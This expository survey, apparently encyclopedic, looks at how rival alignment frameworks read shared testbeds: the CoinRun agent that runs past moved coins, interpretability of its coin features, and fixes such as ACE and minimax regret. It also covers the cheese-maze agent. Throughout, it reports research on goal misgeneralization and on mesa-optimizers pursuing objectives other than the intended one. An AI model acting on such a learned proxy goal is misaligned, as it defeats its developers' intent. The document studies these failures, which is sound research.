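# Shared testbeds in AI alignment: how rival frameworks read the same experiments

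## Frameworks, testbeds and what a fair test requires

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. To build a modern AI system, developers choose a network, a training procedure and a measure of success. The procedure, rather than a person, then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well. Developers can therefore build a network that scores well without knowing what it has learned. Alignment researchers use different frameworks, or sets of concepts and assumptions, to explain what trained systems learn and how they may go wrong.

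Much of the disagreement between frameworks concerns future systems that nobody can examine yet. Researchers can instead examine a testbed, which is a trained network, environment or technique that several groups can study with the same code or weights. Researchers with rival views have studied four testbeds: an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, an agent that looks for cheese in mazes, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, and steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal numbers to change its behaviour without retraining. A shared testbed lets each group rerun the other's experiment, but whether this narrows the disagreement depends mostly on what each side committed to before seeing the results.

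### Agents, language models and ways to look inside

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its environment and acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The policy is the network that chooses actions based on what the agent observes, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The situations the agent meets during training make up the training distribution. Researchers evaluate the trained agent on a test distribution, which they can make as different from the training distribution as they like.

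*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses an imaginary case to show why the difference matters. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that rewarded reaching something red would have given the same rewards in every training maze. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may head for the door or for the red object, and we can't tell which from its training score.

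Language models learn from text instead. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict the next one. Most current models are transformers, networks that carry a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, with each layer mixing in information from earlier tokens. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the final step compactly. The model turns the context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, keeps a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and assigns the probabilities

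$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right).$$

The larger the product of the two vectors, the more probable the token. The tokens don't have to be words, so the same kind of network can learn to predict moves in a game.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input; $\lambda(x)$ is an example. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. To find out what activations contain, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from them. They might collect activations for thousands of sentences, label each sentence as singular or plural, train the probe on part of the collection and test it on the rest. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers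 need to intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts.

### The positions

Hubinger and colleagues built their framework, learned optimization, on the difference between what a system has been optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for itself. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is itself a search over network weights, and it might produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and they call the goal it pursues its mesa-objective. Trainers specify the base objective,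 such as the reward, but not the mesa-objective, which only has to have produced good scores in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors that are all red might learn to plan routes to red things. It would do well in training, but if the doors were later blue, it would still plan competent routes to red things instead of to the doors.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot establish it. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour its "behavioral objective", and they note that even a brick arguably has one. They also assume that a system that performs internal search can be expected to have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

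Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from human learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement created and particular contexts activate. For example, when someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to tell the joke. Many such events form a friendship shard. *Shard Theory*, an overview by a participant in a research training programme, extends the idea to reinforcement learners in general and aims to explain how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns. The host of the alignment podcast AXRP, interviewing Pope in 2023, likewise presented the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with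 human learning within a lifetime. On this account, the agent in the red-door mazes need not have a single goal. It could be attracted both to doors and to red things, with its surroundings determining which attraction prevails.

The utility-theoretic view, also called consequentialist because it ranks actions by their outcomes, describes an agent as maximizing one fixed measure of value across situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) motivates this view with an example about pizza. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free, and ends with the same slice and a penny less. No assignment of numbers to toppings fits those preferences. The essay's general lesson is that an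 agent that avoids all self-defeating behaviour of this kind must look, from outside, as if it had a consistent utility function. The essay itself includes the qualification "from outside", since the agent need not have any such numbers in its head.

Critics have attacked the argument at two points. *There are no coherence theorems* sets it out in steps: theorems state that an agent which cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones that some other available strategy beats); sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies; so they will be representable as maximizing expected utility. The title denies the first premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* discusses a point from the researcher Rohin Shah that matters more for experiments. Any history of behaviour fits some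 utility function, because one can always write down a function that ranks exactly that history above all others. The claim that advanced agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility therefore rules out nothing an experimenter could observe, unless someone adds an assumption, for instance that the utility function is simple or that it depends on a few recognisable things in the world.

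The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store features as directions in activation space. It is a claim about representations, not a full alignment framework, and it implies nothing about a system's goals. The best-known example comes from older word models, in which the vector for "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though one direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current usage to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, and counts two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

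The linear representation hypothesis is popular but imprecise. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a nonlinear feature in one model doesn't rule out linear features elsewhere. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the evaluation data before calling a claim testable. They also find that a large share of the literature assumes linearity to justify its tools, including linear probes and steering vectors. Researchers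 who use these tools in a dispute about goals can therefore rely on the hypothesis without saying so.

### Why a shared object settles little

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty more than a century ago. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis yields an observable prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, the experiment does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong. Duhem's example was Foucault's test of two theories of light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied the reverse, and the result favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that the result counted against the particle theory's whole system of assumptions,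 and that physicists could have rebuilt that system around particles if they had wanted to.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes justified. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They later tried to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the deviation.

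When an alignment experiment goes against a framework, its defenders can often blame something other than the framework. Suppose the maze agent, faced with a blue door, goes to the red object. A believer in learned optimization can infer a mesa-objective about redness, a shard theorist a strong red-shard, and a utility theorist a utility function that values red things. If the agent had gone to the door, each could have explained it the same way, in terms of doors. If it goes to whichever is closer, that seems to favor shard theory, but someone can reply that a single objective may discount distant rewards, or that the network was too small to learn to plan at all. Both replies might be true, but they are made only after the result is known.

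Accommodation means explaining a result after it is known, without having predicted it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much more a successful prediction should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and says the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first flip, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about the last flip, because that record suggests a reliable method. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions deserved no extra weight and were fit only to impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that timing adds nothing, and that predicted hypotheses look stronger only because people who risk a prediction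 usually have independent grounds for it. According to *State of the field*, philosophers who favour prediction now largely agree that accommodated evidence gives some support, and argue only that prediction gives more or better support.

The quarrel matters less for alignment research than it might seem. Even if Keynes was right about confirmation, recording a prediction before the result fixes the auxiliary assumptions before anyone knows which ones will be convenient. But if both frameworks predict that the agent will reach the red object, its doing so gives no reason to prefer either one. A discriminating prediction can separate them. Someone records it before the result, and one framework implies it while the other implies that it is false or unlikely.

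### Rivals who agreed on the test

Consciousness researchers have tried this on a large scale. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report an experiment by the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together advocates of two theories and researchers committed to neither. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, and is located mainly towards the back of the cortex. In global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is essential to this. The two camps and the neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues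 (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan two years before the results. Neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 participants, using three methods, and analysed the data.

One contrast was between the theories' predictions about brain activity while a person looks at a picture for up to a second and a half. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture stayed. Workspace theory predicted a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis of recordings from inside the skull, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. Integrated information theory met the agreed criteria on this point but failed on another, because the sustained synchronization it required within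 the back of the cortex did not appear.

Ferrante and colleagues declared no winner. They published the neutral group's assessment and left room for each camp's own interpretation. They also acknowledged in advance that theorists could use the escape Duhem described, keeping the mathematical or computational core of a theory and revising only its proposed location in the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) add in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that several other theories share the predictions under test, so an experiment can challenge a theory without distinguishing it from those others. To distinguish between theories, an experiment must test opposed commitments about the same quantity. Still, each camp got a specific result that it had agreed beforehand to count as a failure, which is more than most theoretical disputes produce.

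No such agreement existed in a recent dispute about language models. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models were more decisive, had fewer circular preferences and fitted a utility function better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a subset of the same outcomes in a different test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most choice-worthy, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A improves. Yet for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only 41.3% of the preference curves rose without a dip across the seven versions with reasoning switched off, and 58.6% did with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase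 with size.

Both findings can be correct. Ajayi and colleagues call their measure deliberately unforgiving, because a whole curve fails if it has one small dip. A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may never be tested on the small variations that expose a reversal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, and defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance. A model could be consistent on one of these measures and erratic on another. More data from the same models will not resolve the parties' disagreement until they agree which measure their claims are about.

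How much a shared testbed can settle therefore turns on four questions:

1. **Did anyone record predictions beforehand?** A memory of having expected the result is weak evidence, and a dated forecast can still be vague enough to fit anything.
2. **Did the frameworks disagree about something observable?** Two vocabularies for the same expected behaviour do not make a test.
3. **Did both sides accept the measurement?** If one side thinks that a probe reads the wrong feature, or that a maze is too simple to call for planning, the result will reach only those who already agreed.
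4. **Did anyone revise a view?** Giving up a framework is the rare case. Changing an auxiliary assumption counts too, provided that the change leads to a new prediction, as the extra planet did for Uranus and for Mercury alike.

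## CoinRun: the agent that ran past the coin

In 2021, an agent trained on CoinRun provided a real counterpart to the imaginary agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, runs and jumps past saws, lava and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. The layout varies, but the coin is always at the far end. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that seeks the end of the level would therefore earn the same reward in every level of the standard game.

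### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The agents saw only the screen pixels and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues then tested them in levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This happened across training runs with different random seeds.

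Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Here the intended objective is to get the coin, and the behavioral objective, the one the agent appears to pursue, is to move right. They contrast goal misgeneralization with capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. In slides for a 2022 conference, they give an example of capability failure from the same game, where they change the contrast to corrupt what the agent sees. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

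To see how stable the effect was, they also trained agents on sets of levels in which some had randomly placed coins. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck (a capability failure) and how often it missed the coin and reached the end (goal misgeneralization). Randomizing the coin in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and more randomization helped further. The group also described the work in an alignment forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), which drew comments from several researchers. One of them, Adam Shimi, read the group's chart as showing roughly a threefold drop in goal misgeneralization at 2%. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose, and guessed that some agents had learned that going right was not enough but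 had not become good at anything else.

An agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so the rates need a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline implied, which suggests that the coin influenced them slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network that has memory, averaging over ten training runs and testing each on 1,000 episodes. The agent's reward was nearly identical when the coin was invisible, so in this version the coin seems to have had no influence. Whether the coin influences the standard agent slightly or not at all may depend on the training setup. The question matters because shard theory includes a claim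 about it.

### Is "move right" a goal?

The word "goal" needs some defence here, since a rule like "hold right and jump over whatever is in the way" hardly sounds like one. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, which they adapt from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. Take the agent's trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions it goes through, and ask which of two mixtures makes it more probable:

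$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The mixture on the left is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over the possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta_{\rm agt}$. The one on the right is the probability if the trajectory came from a "device", a policy that isn't optimizing anything. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average.

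Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, on paths they generated themselves. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The definition therefore sorts clear cases correctly. But they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they didn't carry it out for CoinRun. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal so far rests on observations of its play. Few observers have objected to it, but the formal test might well classify the agent as a device.

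One further experiment ruled out the possibility that the agent's goal was to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, where the coin usually stood. The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic guides the actor's training, but the agent doesn't use it when it acts. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent might be trying to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through it every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

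The actor had therefore learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "be at the wall". That is awkward for anyone who hopes to find one objective inside the network. Anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or turn back to it, and would have been wrong in all 114 cases. But both hypotheses were about which single proxy the agent pursued, so the result doesn't favour any of the rival frameworks.

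### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

A year earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had examined a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. To find what raised and lowered the agent's value estimate, they used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to an output. They grouped the layer's activations into a handful of features, many of which matched objects in the game, including saws, enemies, the ends of platforms and coins. Coins raised the value estimate. At one point the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step.

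They confirmed part of this by editing the network's weights. When they blinded it to saws, the share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Making the saws themselves invisible raised that share to 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but none for coins.

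To check whether the agent in the 2020 study was after the coin, as the results seemed to suggest, jbkjr and Langosco ran the published network in levels where the coin had been moved. It ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, as their own agents had. When they repeated the attribution analysis on those levels, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. No single feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings, and several features responded to saws or coloured ground as well as coins. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

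Jacob Hilton objected in the comments that the published network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the new levels came from a later version with a slightly different display, so more had changed than the coin's position. Hilton proposed selecting the features in the original game, computing their influence in the modified one, and checking whether the coin feature was less active or mattered less to the value estimate. Hilton didn't contest the main finding, and wrote that there was "no doubt" that reaching the end was the better description of what the agent was trying to do.

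If X has always appeared with something else in training, a detector for X that feeds the agent's estimate of success is weak evidence that X is the agent's goal. Intervening on the coin feature in ordinary levels might not have settled the question either, because the wall would still have been there.

Hilton and colleagues had also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which links how interpretable a network's features are to how varied its training was. For example, they expected people to be able to interpret the features for objects in the game when training varied the arrangement of objects enough, and not otherwise. Agents they trained on only 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of unseen levels, and their features were mostly hard to interpret. With 100,000 levels, agents completed about 99%, and two researchers judged between 70% and 96% of the features interpretable. The hypothesis fits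 the coin result, because layouts varied and the coin's position did not. But it concerned whether people can understand features, and nobody used it beforehand to predict where the agent would run.

### Inner misalignment or poor generalization?

The CoinRun group wanted examples that would convince machine-learning researchers outside alignment of a problem that, jbkjr and Langosco wrote, might "already seem obvious" to those inside. They removed an ambiguity that had always been in the game and observed what the agent did. It was a good demonstration, but no one had recorded a prediction that the agent would turn back for the coin.

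Researchers still disputed what the CoinRun experiments had demonstrated. Hubinger and colleagues had introduced inner alignment as the problem of making a learned optimizer's objective match the one its trainers specified. By 2021 the term had two uses, and jbkjr and Langosco's group thought the difference deserved a separate discussion.

In the objective-focused sense, inner misalignment means that the trained model runs a search guided by an explicit mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. CoinRun doesn't show this, since nobody had found a search or a represented objective in the network. Rohin Shah favoured the generalization-focused sense, which covers any model that acts competently towards the wrong end outside its training distribution, whatever the mechanism. The CoinRun agent is a clear example of inner misalignment in this second sense.

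The generalization-focused use avoids claims about internal structure, but it can make capability failures disappear by definition. Some objective fits any history of behaviour, so every agent can count as perfectly competent at its own objective, including one that runs into a saw. To bring capability failures back, an observer has to decide which actions were mistakes and which were strange preferences, and behaviour alone doesn't settle that. The line between goal failures and capability failures is therefore blurry. One could say that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, or that it never acquired the capability of chasing coins. The CoinRun group preferred the first description because the agent had kept so much of its skill at getting through levels, which is sensible but is a judgement about which description is more natural.

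Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization" and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it, though they allow that the two might coincide on a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization. They called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure" in earlier versions of the work and adopted "goal misgeneralization" at Shah's suggestion.

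No one in the forum comments reported changing their mind about the substance. Shah was glad that someone had "finally" run the experiments and singled out CoinRun as a particularly clear case. Shah and Evan Hubinger, first author on the learned-optimization paper, had both advised the project, so their views of it are not independent. Hubinger's only comment under the post was a moderation note.

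The experiment would have needed to show search to count as evidence for learned optimization specifically. Researchers could test for search, for instance, with levels where the agent has to go left for a while to reach the right-hand end. An agent that plans routes to the end should take the detour, while one that follows a rule about moving right should get stuck.

### A definition without a goal inside

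Shah and colleagues turned the generalization-focused use into a definition. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, three things hold:

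- the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal,
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They stress that none of this requires the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything. Nor does it require reinforcement learning. They apply the definition to a language model prompted with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked for the value of 6 before answering. It had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question first.

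Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. Otherwise, they classify the failure as one of capability. The CoinRun case would therefore count as a capability failure if teaching the agent to collect moved coins took about as long as training a new agent. Their replication doesn't include that test. It shows that agents trained with coins placed uniformly in the rightmost 20% of levels can find coins anywhere, but those agents saw varied coin positions from the start.

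The definition also rules out fewer outcomes than it might appear to, because it doesn't specify which goal a model will learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their lens "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal or the misgeneralized one. That depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues had expected agents to prefer proxies that use simpler features than the intended objective, or that give feedback more often. "Move right" fits the first description rather well, but they give no measure of simplicity for ranking the candidate goals before training.

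### Would the agent take a detour?

Shard theorists wrote down a prediction about CoinRun. *Team Shard Status Report* describes the plans of a small group, including Quintin Pope, that was studying how the rewards an agent receives in training shape what it comes to value. The group had trained an agent to play CoinRun well and planned to test it outside its training distribution. They described three possible outcomes, in which the agent valued only coins, a small handful of proxies for coins, or all the proxies that had accompanied coins in training. They wrote that shard theory mostly predicts the third, and would be "very nearly falsified" if the agent valued only coins.

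They also explained in the comments that they would measure this by offering the agent several proxies at once, arranged so that pursuing one takes time away from another, and varying how close each one is. If the agent goes out of its way for a proxy, it must care about that proxy to some extent, and if it never does, it hasn't come to value it. This is a much better test than watching the agent run past one coin, because an agent with a single fixed goal and an agent with several context-dependent attractions could behave differently in it.

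The outcome that would have nearly falsified the theory was already very unlikely, because Langosco and colleagues had published results showing that the standard agent was indifferent to moved coins. When a commenter asked whether the "small handful of proxies" referred to that result, the team said yes and admitted that they had not considered it enough in their early planning. They then switched to language models playing text adventures, from which they expected to learn more. They therefore did not use CoinRun to test the part of the prediction that was still open, the distinction between a few proxies and all of them.

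Another commenter raised the more basic objection that most machine-learning researchers would already expect a not very smart model to follow rough proxies. If shard theory is wrong, the commenter argued, it is probably wrong about smarter models, which might drop the proxies they learned early in training and aim for something else. On this view, neither outcome in CoinRun would be much evidence for or against the theory. Answering a related question, the team said that they expected predictable patterns in which proxies an agent learns and were betting on this, while most alignment researchers expected little predictability. An experimenter could test this disagreement by forecasting the proxies from the training conditions.

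The existing CoinRun results bear slightly on the bet. By the team's detour criterion, an agent that runs past a coin in plain view places little or no value on coins. This counts against a strong version of shard theory in which everything that reliably preceded reward gains some influence over the agent's decisions, since the coin was on screen just before every reward the agent got. The small effect of the coin in Langosco and colleagues' baseline comparison would support the theory, while Shah and colleagues' null result with invisible coins would count against it. The difference between the actor and the critic is not much help, because the critic doesn't make decisions, which are what shards are supposed to influence.

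### Two rewards and one set of levels

Stuart Armstrong's group attributed the failure mainly to the training data. Two reward functions, "get the coin" and "get to the right", agree on every training level, and an ordinary agent follows the simpler one. The group proposes concept extrapolation, which means extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments where those concepts no longer agree. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that they solved the problem with an algorithm they call ACE.

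The agent first trains on ordinary levels and records which situations bring reward. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, receiving no reward information, and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compares the two sets of images and produces two hypotheses about the true reward. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A human looks at a high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picks the intended hypothesis. The agent then trains for 100,000 more time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" variant skips the human's choice and pursues the average of the two hypotheses.

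Armstrong and colleagues tested on 50,000 new levels and included a baseline that only moves right, at random mixing in jumps:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent got the coin in most levels, but it beat the crude baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, a lead that Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute to its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level it passed the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The jumping looks more like the result of a rule about moving right than of a plan to get somewhere.

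This is a partial solution at best. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and there is no score for an agent trained on the true reward with moved coins, so it's hard to tell how many of those misses come from misidentifying the goal and how many from dying on the way. Besides the single bit of human feedback, ACE relied on exploration and further training in the new kind of level, neither of which Langosco and colleagues' agents had. ACE is also proprietary, so other groups cannot simply rerun it, and part of the advantage of a shared testbed is lost.

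If ambiguity in the data is the whole problem, an agent that keeps both hypotheses and learns which one is right should pursue the coin. The ACE result supports that, but it is also consistent with the other readings. Shah and colleagues had already suggested keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to humans where the functions disagree. A shard theorist can say that the extra training strengthened an attraction to coins. The result may be most useful for applying Shah and colleagues' definition. If the final 100,000 time steps built on the earlier training, as the description suggests, they were a tiny addition to the 200 million that the standard agent needed, and they noticeably improved coin collection. Improving that much with so little extra training is roughly what it would mean for the agent to have had the capability all along.

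### Cures that suit every reading

The easiest fix is to move the coin in some training levels, but someone has to realize in advance that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a training method that searches for such levels automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can miss out on a substantial amount of true reward. In standard CoinRun, the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\alpha$, is zero.

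Standard training maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. If the total reward for each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, the proportion of distinguishing levels. Training always stops slightly short of the optimum, within some $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with this policy, even if the policy does badly once distinguishing levels become common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a precise version of this.

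Their alternative uses regret, the gap between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what the current policy earns. An adversary picks the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains to make even that worst case small:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} \left( \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda) \right),$$

where $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average true reward of policy $\pi$ on a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. If an agent ignores the coin, the adversary gains by choosing levels where that is costly, and the agent then has to learn from them. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any distribution of the available levels. The guarantee assumes that the reward signal stays correct in the levels the adversary picks.

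They tested the idea in three small grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games, including mazes with cheese. Standard training misgeneralized in two of them until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, but was already robust at 1% in the third. The regret-based methods generally worked with much smaller shares. The strongest combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of regret, and it worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But exact regret is rarely available in practice, and with estimated regret the same adversary did worse than standard training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. If no training levels are distinguishing, as in standard CoinRun, the adversary has nothing to amplify unless its edits can create such levels, which in CoinRun would mean moving the coin.

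Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2% result in CoinRun as preventing goal misgeneralization, a stronger claim than the threefold drop Shimi read from the original chart. However, their own experiments give less reason to treat 2% as a general rule.

These fixes don't help us choose between the readings, because every reading predicts that rewarding the agent for coins away from the wall will help. In the learned optimization account, a mesa-objective of reaching the right would now score worse in training. In shard theory, the new rewards reinforce an attraction to coins, and in the account from Armstrong's group, they remove the ambiguity. The theorems from Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't favor any reading either, since they model when goal misgeneralization is possible and leave out inductive bias.

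Corrective examples had a large effect at 2% in CoinRun, while two of the grid worlds needed about 10%. Shimi had suggested in 2021 that the number needed might depend on how much simpler the proxy is than the intended goal. Shimi was puzzled that CoinRun needed so few, since "always move right" seems far simpler than "find the coin". A numerical prediction of the threshold for a new game could have helped distinguish the frameworks, but neither the learned-optimization nor the shard literature offered one.

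*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to setting up that kind of contest. It frames the problem as predicting how an agent will behave in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained, and covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 such environments. With that many cases, supporters of a rival framework could use it to forecast results for pipelines nobody has run yet, and researchers could score those forecasts against a simple statistical guess.

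## The cheese maze: what was predicted and what the agent did

Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. Shard theorists had another chance, with one of these agents, to make the kind of forecast they had planned for CoinRun. In early 2023 a team led by the shard theorist Alex Turner recorded private predictions about the agent and experimented on it. Before publishing the results, Turner invited the public to predict them too.

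### A mouse with a choice

The agent is a mouse in a maze on a 25-by-25 grid. The maze can be as small as 3 by 3, with solid wall filling the rest of the grid. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze. When it reaches the cheese, it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, explain that Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such agents, each for as long as the CoinRun agents. The cheese appeared at random within a region in the top-right corner, and the size of that region varied between agents from a single square to 15 by 15 squares. Turner's team mostly studied the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

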